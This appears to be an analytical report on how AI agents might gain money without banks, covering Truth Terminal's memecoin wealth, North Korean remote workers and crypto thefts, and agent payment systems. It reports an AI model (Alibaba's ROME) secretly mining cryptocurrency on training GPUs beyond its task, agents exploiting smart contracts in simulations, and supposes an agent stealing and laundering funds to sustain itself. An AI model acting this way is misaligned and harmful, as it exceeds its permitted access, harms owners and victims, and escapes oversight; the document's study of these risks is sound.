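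The agents could trade only shares at first. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrency. It also names Webull, Public.com and eToro among the companies with related services. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers approve each trade in advance unless they turn this setting off.

The customer is still the account holder of record, so any profit belongs to the customer, who can withdraw it or close the account. In its terms, Robinhood (2026) makes customers responsible for every order their agent places and says it neither supervises nor audits the agents. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 Robinhood customers.

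The end of US regulators' pattern day trader rule on 1 June 2026 also helps small accounts. The rule applied to accounts below $25,000, and TheStreet explains that it locked out Robinhood customers who made four day trades within five days. Under that rule, an agent with $10,000 could not have traded shares as often as the models in Alpha Arena traded cryptocurrency.

A decentralised exchange such as Hyperliquid doesn't require traders to identify themselves. The trader deposits a stablecoin from a wallet and signs each order with a private key, and software can do both. An owner who wants to keep control can give an agent a second key that can place trades but not withdraw money, similar to Robinhood's arrangement. An agent with the main key could keep its own profits.

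Even there, others can interfere with trades. In March 2025, after a trader manipulated the price of a token called JELLY, the operators of the computers that run Hyperliquid's network voted to end trading in it and settled all open positions at a price they chose.

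## Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a cryptocurrency fortune

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. It became known as the first AI millionaire in October 2024, after a stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on its jokes and other people sent some of the tokens to its wallet. Its creator, the researcher Andy Ayrey, selected its posts and controlled the wallet. Unlike the models in Alpha Arena, which had to risk money to make any, Truth Terminal received its money as gifts.

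### From a joke religion to a million dollars

In early 2024, Ayrey had two copies of Anthropic's Claude talk to each other endlessly and put the conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. According to Dodge's (2025) profile in the online publication Pirate Wires, the copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture that people once shared online to shock each other. Ayrey thought the idea would spread.

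Ayrey then tried to make a model of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He started from Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, and trained it on his own chats with Claude. Because of a mistake in his code, most of the training text came from exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model produced crude, attention-seeking text and professed devotion to the goatse religion. In July 2024 he gave it an account on X, which gained 8,000 followers in a week.

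One of the first was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The chatbot told him it needed money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and he offered it $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the payment, and that the money was for the chatbot's projects, including a token launch. Qu and colleagues cited a cost of a dollar an hour for one cheap model. At that rate, $50,000 would run a chatbot continuously for almost six years, so Truth Terminal was probably solvent before anyone created a token.

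On 10 October 2024, according to Blockworks, somebody launched a token called GOAT on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token in minutes. Nobody knows who created it. The name is short for Goatseus Maximus, a figure from the chatbot's posts. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that a user on X asked the chatbot for a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT. The chatbot posted one and soon had about 1.93 million tokens, which Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) valued at $635,000 on 15 October.

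The next table shows how the value of those tokens changed. The last row assumes that a billion GOAT exist, which is about right.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $635,000 |
| 20 October | $0.52 | $1.0 million |
| Highest price by 25 October | $0.85 | $1.6 million |
| 25 October | $0.70 | $1.4 million |
| Later peak | $1.30 | $2.5 million |

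The price dropped sharply between the first two peaks because someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human had written it. Buyers evidently cared that a machine was behind the joke, much as the customers of AI Village did.

By the end of 2025 GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak price, which would make the same 1.93 million tokens worth less than $250,000. The wallet also held other tokens. The most successful was Fartcoin, which also came from the chatbot's posts. Fartcoin peaked in January 2025, when all the tokens in existence had a paper value of $2.4 billion.

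### How a joke became money

GOAT and Fartcoin are memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on a joke, a celebrity or an internet trend. A memecoin usually pays no interest and gives its owner no share in a business, so its price depends on how many people want to buy it. Most buyers hope to sell it for more than they paid.

Truth Terminal's posts attracted an audience, and someone turned a phrase from them into a token, GOAT. Other people sent tokens to the chatbot's public address. Sending tokens this way requires neither the recipient's consent nor a KYC check. Buyers pushed up GOAT's price, which made the gifts in the wallet valuable. The chatbot contributed the posts, including one that endorsed GOAT, and the address.

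The gifts make sense as advertising, and Arkham suspected that people sent some of the tokens for marketing. In an invented example, someone launches a memecoin, buys 50 million tokens for $250, and sends the chatbot two million of them, which cost $10. If the chatbot mentions the coin and the price rises to one cent, the sender's other 48 million tokens have a paper value of $480,000. If the chatbot ignores the gift, the sender has lost little.

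According to Dodge, people made thousands of memecoins in the chatbot's honour and constantly wrote to it hoping for an endorsement. One account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave, and the chatbot posted about that account's token. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the chatbot's contact with cryptocurrency promoters.

In accounting terms, these gifts fall somewhere between donations and promotion fees. If an agent deliberately sold endorsements, its earnings would be closer to revenue, but the money would still come from people who bought the tokens later. A memecoin produces no income, so any money one holder takes out must come from another buyer.

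### What the tokens could be sold for

The paper value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The owner may get far less than that by selling, because the latest price can come from a tiny purchase and a large sale will push the price down.

Memecoins often trade through a pool, a shared reserve of the token and some other currency. Anyone can buy tokens from the pool or sell tokens into it. In a common type of pool, the number of tokens T times the number of dollars D has to stay the same after every trade, apart from fees:

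T × D = k

The price of a token is D/T. Suppose a pool contains 4 million tokens and $2 million, so that a token costs 50 cents and k is 8 trillion. An agent owns 2 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper, and sells them all at once. The pool now has 6 million tokens, and under the rule it keeps only 8 trillion ÷ 6 million, or about $1.33 million. The agent gets the other $667,000, and the price falls to 22 cents.

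The pool's size matters a great deal. In each row below, the agent sells 2 million tokens at a starting price of 50 cents.

| Pool before the sale | Agent receives | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million tokens and $10 million | $909,000 | 41 cents |
| 4 million tokens and $2 million | $667,000 | 22 cents |
| 1 million tokens and $500,000 | $333,000 | 6 cents |

The market value of a whole memecoin is even more misleading. A billion tokens priced at 50 cents each have a total market value of $500 million. But if the owners of the 996 million tokens outside the middle pool could sell only into that pool, they would receive less than $2 million in total, because the pool contains only $2 million.

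Truth Terminal was in a better position than this, because its wallet held only about 0.2% of all GOAT and many people were trading the token. Lazar thought in October 2024 that it could probably have sold its holdings for a good part of their paper value. Selling slowly would also have helped, as long as new buyers kept arriving. But anyone could watch the wallet on the blockchain, and other owners might have rushed to sell once they saw the chatbot selling.

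Ayrey and the chatbot's finance committee discussed this difficulty in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that they accepted an anonymous private offer for some of the wallet's Fartcoin and completed the sale on 21 January. A private sale bypasses the pool, and the terms barred the buyer from reselling in a way that would affect the market price. The article doesn't give the number of tokens or the price.

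The timing was good, since Fartcoin peaked that month. But part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, so the sale converted only some of the fortune into assets more dependable than memecoins.

### Who chose the posts and controlled the wallet

Ayrey has said that Truth Terminal wrote all its posts itself, but he approved them before they appeared, according to Blockworks. Lazar reports that Ayrey removed racist content, allowed sexual content, and chose which messages the chatbot answered. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he went through the model's possible continuations of a text, looking for the most novel ones.

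This kind of selection can make a chatbot seem much funnier than it is. If Ayrey rejected nine drafts for every one he posted, to use an invented ratio, the chatbot would still have written every post, but followers would see only the best tenth of its drafts.

Ayrey also controlled the money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports his statement that he managed the wallet and would not touch its holdings until he had transferred it to a trust or similar body with transparent rules. Lazar notes that many people tried to trick the chatbot into sending them funds, which was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

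Ayrey's control probably saved the money. A chatbot that promotes a token after a threat about a microwave might also send a payment after a threat. Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, so it might have given the fortune away without being tricked if it had held its own private key. A human custodian has weaknesses too. Dodge reports that a man in Australia hacked Ayrey, cheated people who bought tokens and, according to Ayrey, lost the money in online casinos.

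People also gave Ayrey himself 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024, and he passed some of it on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the chatbot worked for trading to be fair.

### The foundation

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation for Truth Terminal. CryptoRank reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the chatbot's wallet and intellectual property. The foundation now manages both. It can hire staff, make grants and buy computer equipment such as graphics processors, and it lets the chatbot enter contracts with the help of human custodians.

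Ayrey described the foundation as a temporary step toward making Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity" in 2025, and he planned a council to run it. In the meantime, people make the decisions. The January sale needed a finance committee and Ayrey, and the contracts need custodians.

A foundation offers some protection against a creator who might otherwise treat the wallet as his own, but how much depends on who can enforce its rules. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law’s Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the law traditionally required a trust to have a human beneficiary mainly so that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustees. A child whose trustees waste her inheritance can sue them, at least through a guardian. Crawford thinks the law most likely permits trusts to maintain AI companions, but warns that such trusts concentrate power in the trustees. A foundation for Truth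 Terminal would have the same problem, because the chatbot is not a legal person and couldn't sue custodians who spent its money badly.

### An AI's fortune or Ayrey's project

Some people consider Truth Terminal an early example of software that gathered a fortune without a job or a bank. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call it an autonomous chatbot and write that Andreessen's $50,000 donation sparked its ambition to launch a token. They run a venture capital firm that invests heavily in both AI and cryptocurrency, so the story serves their interests.

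But they have a point about how the money arrived. No bank, employer or platform had to approve the gifts of GOAT, and the senders needed only an address. The chatbot's writing also influenced what people did, and an agent that can get people to do things for it may not need to do them itself. Ayrey told Agnew that the chatbot had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

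The sceptical view is that Ayrey ran a publicity project and held the money. He trained the model, chose its posts, controlled the wallet and was legally responsible for it. The chatbot could not spend any money without him, so it was still at level 1 in Qu and colleagues' scheme, although it nominally had over a million dollars.

There is also little evidence that the chatbot had a plan. Its posts about buying its own data centre sound like an agent seeking resources, and Dodge reports that it wanted to get onto other computers, but Ayrey had trained it on conversations full of such themes. He also warns that language models simulate people well and that users too readily believe the models have a soul. The people around the chatbot were considering a token anyway. Andreessen's grant in July was partly for a token launch, and Lazar mentions that Ayrey signalled in August that he intended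 something similar, but a stranger launched one first.

Sceptics are right that the chatbot did not control the money, but this was partly Ayrey's choice. He could have given it its own key, or one of the newer wallets that let an agent spend up to a limit. The gifts would still have arrived, but spending them would have been harder, because the foundation's staff and contracts require a legal body and people to act for it.

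### The other tokens

Lazar writes that before Truth Terminal inspired GOAT, someone had launched a memecoin for Fi, another AI account on X, but it did not take off. Fi happened to have an exchange with Truth Terminal just before GOAT's rise, and few people would remember Fi otherwise.

Most of the thousands of tokens created in Truth Terminal's honour also came to little. Blockworks remarks that 99.9% of the millions of memecoins on the same blockchain are half-baked attempts to exploit current events. That figure is an opinion, not a measured failure rate, but the contrast with such coins explains part of GOAT's appeal, since buyers could tell themselves that AI had spent months preparing it.

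Even most of the successful imitators were short-lived. ai16z, the token of an investment fund built around an AI imitation of Andreessen, was worth more than $2 billion on paper in early January 2025 and had lost over 90% of that by April.

Buyers of much better-known memecoins have done badly too. *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their total loss at $3.8 billion, or about $4,000 each, while Donald Trump disclosed $636 million in earnings. Truth Terminal received its tokens for nothing and so can hardly lose money on them, unlike the people who buy those tokens later.

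An agent that tried to repeat Truth Terminal's success would therefore need a lot of luck. If one imitator in a thousand ended up with $1 million that it could withdraw, the average would be $1,000 per imitator. At a dollar an hour, that would pay for about six weeks of posting, but Truth Terminal had been on X for three months before anyone launched GOAT.

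## North Korea's remote workers and cryptocurrency thefts

North Korea is the largest known case of people raising capital through computers while shut out of ordinary banking. Thousands of its citizens do remote jobs for foreign companies under other people's names, and its hackers steal cryptocurrency. TRM Labs, an American company that traces blockchain payments, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (October 2026) that the thefts alone have totaled $12.8 billion since 2017. About half of that came from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026.

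Unlike Truth Terminal, which received its tokens from willing donors, North Korea has to get its money past companies and governments that are trying to stop it, and much of the money never gets through.

### Remote jobs under other people's names

A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that North Korea had about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 at home, who together brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. That is $62,500 to $150,000 per worker, which is believable for programmers on American salaries. The panel closed that year after a Russian veto, and 11 countries, including the United States, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue its work. According to WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025), the new team found thousands of workers in at least eight countries.

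These totals are rough. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the team's report as one of the most comprehensive accounts available, but notes that that report draws on submissions from member states and on private intelligence, which outsiders can't easily check. The member states also all want sanctions enforced.

US court cases provide firmer evidence about smaller sums. The following table covers three of them.

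| Helpers | What they did | Employers deceived | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Used the identities of over 80 Americans and set up shell companies | More than 100 | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen American identities to the workers | 40 | 60 months |
| Matthew Knoot | Made a worker in China appear to be in Nashville | At least 4 | Convicted and sentenced |

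BleepingComputer's *US disrupts North Korean IT worker "laptop farm" scheme in 16 states* gives the details of the Wangs' scheme, and HR Dive reports their sentences. Didenko, a Ukrainian, also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. In Knoot's case, the Department says that companies paid the workers over $250,000 in about a year, and that tax records listed most or all of that pay under the name of a real American whose identity the group had stolen.

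The workers needed helpers to supply an identity that would pass the employer's checks, receive the laptop the employer sent, and accept the salary and pass it on. An indictment from January 2025 charges two North Koreans, as well as two Americans and a Mexican who allegedly did this work for them. SecurityWeek reports that the two Americans received laptops at their homes. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm because it may contain dozens of computers from different employers.

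US prosecutors say the Wangs' scheme brought in more than $5 million and paid its American helpers at least $696,000, or about 14% of the revenue. An online marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr may charge a similar percentage, but the helpers risked nine years in prison.

Police could arrest the scheme's helpers, but a programmer in Pyongyang is unlikely to be arrested on an American warrant. Police arrested all three helpers in the January 2025 case. In June 2025, American investigators acted in 16 states, seizing 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*. Five more people pleaded guilty that November, according to its *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue Generation*. The department calls its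 campaign the Domestic Enabler Initiative.

The cases that reached court involve a few million dollars, far less than even the low estimate of $250 million a year. Either most workers go undetected, the estimates are too high, or both. But the cases establish that people with no right to work in the United States got jobs at well over a hundred companies there and were paid salaries, mostly for work they actually did.

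Being paid in cryptocurrency let the workers avoid banks but didn't protect the money from seizure. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million* described how workers had built up millions in cryptocurrency for the North Korean government, and linked the funds to Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. American authorities had already seized or frozen the money in 2022 and 2023, so the workers could no longer spend it. In September 2026, according to Financial News (2026), a judge awarded the authorities only part of it because they had not adequately identified the addresses holding the rest.

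An AI agent trying to get such a job would need the same three kinds of help. It might do some of the programming more cheaply than a person, but it can't take delivery of a laptop. Freelance platforms don't send out laptops, so an agent could work there with fewer helpers, though it would still need somebody's identity document.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). It said they had already converted some of the assets and spread them over thousands of addresses. The sanctions monitors value the theft at $1.4 billion. North Korea's remote workers would take more than two years to earn that much, even at the UN panel's highest estimate of their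 income.

Reports on such thefts often confuse tracing, freezing and recovering the stolen money. Analysts have *traced* money if they know which addresses hold it. An issuer or custodian has *frozen* money if it prevents the holder from moving it. The victim has *recovered* money only when it has the money back. Tracing is relatively easy because blockchains are public, but it doesn't stop the holder from spending the money.

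Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 20 March 2025 that investigators could still trace about 89% of the stolen money. By 21 April, according to Zhou, that share had fallen to 69%, investigators had lost track of 28%, and companies had frozen just under 4%, or about $54 million. So the thieves still controlled more than $1.3 billion two months after the theft, although much of the world's cryptocurrency industry was looking for it.

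Most of the stolen money was in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Ether has no issuer, so investigators could freeze the money only when it reached a company willing to cooperate.

### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about four times as large. TRM Labs reports that about $6.36 billion left its wallets, most of it within about 20 minutes. Other estimates range from $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion. According to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), TRM Labs and its competitor Chainalysis blamed TraderTraitor within a day, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on 31 October. North Korea denies involvement.

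This time a large part of the money was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), the thieves exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million in just under 20 minutes, evidently accepting a 12% loss to avoid a freeze. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

The next table compares the two thefts. The sums still in circulation are calculated from the other figures.

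| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 February 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Stolen | about $1.4 billion | about $6.3 billion |
| Frozen | $54 million after two months | $2.85 billion after four weeks |
| Share frozen | 4% | 45% |
| Still in circulation | over $1.3 billion | about $3.45 billion |

The higher share for Binance partly reflects faster cooperation, but the kind of asset probably matters more. Despite the higher share, the thieves kept more than twice as much money as they had from Bybit. The day after the theft, TRM Labs calculated that $2.4 billion of the thieves' holdings was in currencies that nobody can freeze at the source.

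Freezing the money did not return it to Binance either. In mid-November a US court authorised the seizure or restraint of over $1.2 billion (The Korea Times, *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil.*, 2026). On 23 November the government asked to take ownership of $1.1 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Some companies return frozen funds only on a formal court order, and Binance had not disclosed how much it had recovered (The Rio Times, *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Its customers did not have to wait, because Binance replaced about 95% of the stolen assets with its own money within days.

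### Yearly totals

Estimates of how much North Korea steals in a year depend on who is counting and on one or two large thefts.

| Period | Amount stolen | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | Sanctions monitors |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

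Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, nearly 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Dawn, *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025*, 2025). The US State Department also arrived at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) gives the other Chainalysis figure and the one for early 2026.

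Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half that of the year before. Two attacks account for $577 million of the $643 million stolen in the first half of the year. TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total to five of about 100 thefts. North Korea's income from theft is very irregular, so one year's total is a poor guide to the next. Its workers' wages are much lower but presumably steadier.

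The analysts also disagree about how much was stolen up to the end of 2025. Chainalysis counted about $6.75 billion, whereas TRM Labs' figures imply about $5.4 billion. Blockchains record where money went but not who sent it, so the companies infer that a theft was North Korean from how the money moved and from other information. Both sell tracing services to governments and exchanges, which gives them a reason to draw attention to large thefts, though they aren't the only sources of evidence for the two biggest.

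### From stolen coins to usable money

Four weeks after the Binance theft, the thieves had not yet turned the vast majority of the money into cash, according to an analysis by Elliptic, another tracing company, cited in Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026). Elliptic counted more than 27,000 wallets, about 55 services and nearly 90,000 transactions involved in moving the money, and said the thieves would still need others, such as private brokers, to cash out the rest.

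Some services helped the thieves, whether they meant to or not. In *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, Howcroft reports for Reuters that more than $600 million passed through THORChain, an exchange that does no KYC checks and says it does not censor transactions. Some of that money may have passed through more than once. The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses. A co-founder replied that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the stolen money, a far smaller share than the 12% the thieves gave up in the first hour.

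The last step is probably slower and more expensive, since a broker who buys stolen coins takes a legal risk and will want a discount. A simple estimate of what thieves can eventually spend is

usable money = S × (1 − f) × (1 − c)

The thieves end up with S(1 − f)(1 − c), where S is the amount stolen, f is the share that issuers and custodians freeze, and c is the share of the rest lost to bad exchange rates, fees and brokers. For Binance, S is $6.3 billion and f is 0.45. If c were only 12%, the thieves would end up with about $3 billion. At 40%, an invented figure, they would end up with about $2.1 billion. Both results assume that nobody freezes any more of the money and that the thieves find enough buyers, so they are better read as upper limits.

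Thieves can also lose money by waiting. *When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* cites a Chainalysis finding that North Korea's laundering usually takes about 45 days and relies on Chinese-language services. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that laundering the Binance money could take months or years. The price of ether fell by 41% over the year to 18 November 2026, so a thief who held ether throughout would have lost more than the Binance thieves lost in their hurried exchange.

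Even so, Redbord points out that North Korea doesn't need to cash out much of the money for the attack to be worthwhile. Reuters puts the full amount at about a sixth of the country's estimated economic output. North Korea may also be able to spend some of it without converting it to cash. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that sanctions monitors found the country uses cryptocurrency directly to trade raw materials and weapons.

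### Why an agent could not simply copy this

North Korean workers and hackers obtained large sums from thousands of kilometres away, despite identity checks at banks, employers and exchanges. People who worry about AI agents sometimes cite this as proof that nobody needs a bank or a valid passport to become rich online, and the case supports part of that claim.

North Korea's remote workers and hackers have the support of a state. It doesn't hand over its hackers, so American courts mostly sentence their helpers. It can pay and train thousands of people for years before they bring in any money. It also has bank representatives abroad and long-standing contacts with brokers who will buy its coins. An agent starting alone would have none of this, and a broker would have little reason to trust it. The broker could keep the agent's coins and send nothing in return, and the agent couldn't go to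 the police or threaten him with government retaliation.

A large staff matters less than some of these other advantages. Elliptic describes the movement of the Binance money as automated, so software already does part of the work that would otherwise require many people. Copies of an agent could also do this work, if the agent could pay for them. Brokers and people who lend identities are harder to replace because they deal with the world outside the computer.

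An agent would also need far less money than a government. Suppose it stole $1 million and companies froze 90% of it. The remaining $100,000 would pay for more than 11 years of operation at the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cited. The agent might not need a broker either, since some companies sell servers and model calls for cryptocurrency. I therefore find the difficulty of cashing out billions only moderately reassuring, because it protects banks and exchanges better from a state than from a program with modest expenses. Still, the agent would have to pay from addresses that investigators may be watching, and a server company that learned where the money came from could refuse it and switch the agent off.

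The threat of prison deters the people whom software would have to hire, even though it can't deter the software itself. A 108-month sentence makes it harder to find someone to receive laptops, whether for a North Korean worker or an AI model.

### AI agents and illicit income

The evidence that AI agents could steal money themselves comes mainly from simulations. In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which agents attacked copies of smart contracts that hold cryptocurrency, in an isolated simulation. Real attackers had exploited the original contracts after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included those attacks. The agents' attacks would have been worth up to $4.6 million.

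The $4.6 million measures ability rather than likely income, because the contracts were known to have flaws, while a real thief has to find them first. When Anthropic had agents search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, they found two new flaws with a simulated value of $3,694. The search with GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476 in model calls, which would leave $218 before any freezes, fees or competition from other attackers.

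Later models are more capable. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a similar test also run in isolation. OpenAI's best model at the time succeeded in about 70% of the attack tasks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Contract owners can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so an agent's chances of exploiting a contract depend on whether its owners do this first.

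Most of the stolen money comes from attacks on companies' systems or operations rather than on such contracts. TRM Labs found that these attacks made up 15% of incidents in the first half of 2026 but caused about 76% of the losses. The remaining incidents, many of them attacks on smart contracts, brought in an average of roughly $1.3 million each. That amount is small for North Korea, but it is far more than an agent needs to pay for a server that costs a few dollars a day.

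An agent can also take computing power instead of money. Researchers at Alibaba report in a paper that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers they used to train ROME, an AI model, to work as an agent. They found that the model had used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a blockchain network rewards with new coins. Mining was not part of any task it had been given. The researchers regard it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results.

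The paper confirms the mining but gives neither an amount nor the owner of the wallet that would have received the coins. It therefore doesn't show that the model earned anything or was mining to get money for a later purpose. Mining on rented processors usually costs more than it brings in, but here Alibaba paid for the processors and the electricity. In response, the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model's environment and trained it on safer behaviour.

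## Cryptocurrency wallets and payment systems built for agents

An agent that has cryptocurrency still needs sellers that accept it and a safe way to sign payments. Companies have been building both. x402, a standard for paying automatically over the web, appeared in May 2025, and in 2026 Coinbase, Circle, MoonPay and others offered wallets designed for agents. A program can now buy data for a few cents without a card or bank account. However, most x402 payments on the main network have gone from a wallet back to itself or to a linked one. The new wallets also mostly keep the private key away from the agent.

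### Buying a forecast for four cents

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402 with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Visa says the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software, now manages it. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a web status code like the 404 a server sends when it can't find a page. The web's designers reserved 402 for a payment system that nobody built at the time.

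Suppose an agent that studies coffee prices wants to buy a four-cent frost forecast for southern Brazil. Its wallet holds 5 USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. The example is hypothetical, but the steps follow Coinbase's *How x402 Works*.

1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a quote: 0.04 USDC, on a particular blockchain, to a particular address.
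3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers, checks the signature and the terms.
5. The server prepares the forecast. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
6. The server delivers the forecast with a record of the payment.

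The agent now has $4.96. It never opened an account with the seller, who knows only its address. Fireblocks, which sells wallet technology, explains that the signature covers one payment of exactly the quoted amount, so the seller can't reuse it to take more.

In the busiest week of the year, AI agents made 8.7 million stablecoin transfers worth about $367,950, an average of four cents each, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*. Cards would be impractical for payments this small because the $0.30 minimum fee that Xu gives for a typical processor is more than seven times the average payment.

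The blockchain charges a fee too, but the facilitator pays it. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the fees for 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. That is 6.5% of the price of the forecast, and would be a much larger share of a payment below one cent. To make such small payments worthwhile, Circle offers a service that collects many signed authorisations and settles them together.

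If the forecast turns out to be for northern Brazil, the agent can't reverse the payment. *Agent Money Benchmark* gives a similar example, in which an agent pays the agreed price and then uses figures from the wrong market, a mistake that wouldn't show up in the payment record.

### How much of the trade is real

Blockchain records are public, so anyone can count x402 payments, but it is harder to tell what they were for. Ling and colleagues examined the payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total.

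Investigators usually look for fake trading by watching for identical amounts at regular intervals. This doesn't work well for agent payments, because a genuine agent may also pay the same tenth of a cent day and night. Ling and colleagues instead traced whether the money ever left the payer's own group of wallets.

| Payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From a wallet to itself, or within a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
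| Between linked wallets | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To a recipient with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of its income to the wallet that had supplied the money. In November 2025, three wallets made a total of about 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Because facilitators pay the fees, an operator can make a service look popular by generating millions of payments almost for free.

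Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments shown to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue from a payer with no known link to that service. The upper figure includes every payment they could not prove fictitious, even those between linked wallets, because a company that manages wallets for many customers would also create such links. Even the upper figure is less than half of the headline amount.

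*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for TRM Labs, reaches a similar result. Facilitators had settled $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that seemed to come from AI agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. Much of the volume in late 2025 seemed to come from people creating memecoins.

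The low percentages depend partly on how Hodge identifies an agent. The tests select payers whose amounts vary, so they exclude an agent that buys the same forecast at the same price every morning. Many useful agents may do that, but so do ordinary scripts, and the blockchain records both in the same way.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reported a much larger total, $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026, because it included every payment with the kind of signature that x402 uses. A single contract for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. Of the payments that looked like software buying things, 83% came from either one wallet on Base that paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days or a cycle of one-cent payments on another blockchain, Polygon. Without those, about 2.2 million payments a month remained.

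x402's competitors have hardly started. One of them, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment company Stripe and its partner Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa.

### Earning money through x402

An agent can also sell through x402, for which it needs a server and an address. The protocol itself involves no KYC check, an obstacle the agent would face at the payout stage on Upwork or Fiverr.

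Most sellers earn almost nothing, though. Coinbase's catalogue contained 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but they collected payments at only 811 addresses. Ling and colleagues found that 624 of these had received at least one payment, 249 had taken at least $10, and 97 at least $100. Qu and colleagues cited a cost of a dollar an hour for one cheap model, so $100 would keep an agent running on it for about four days.

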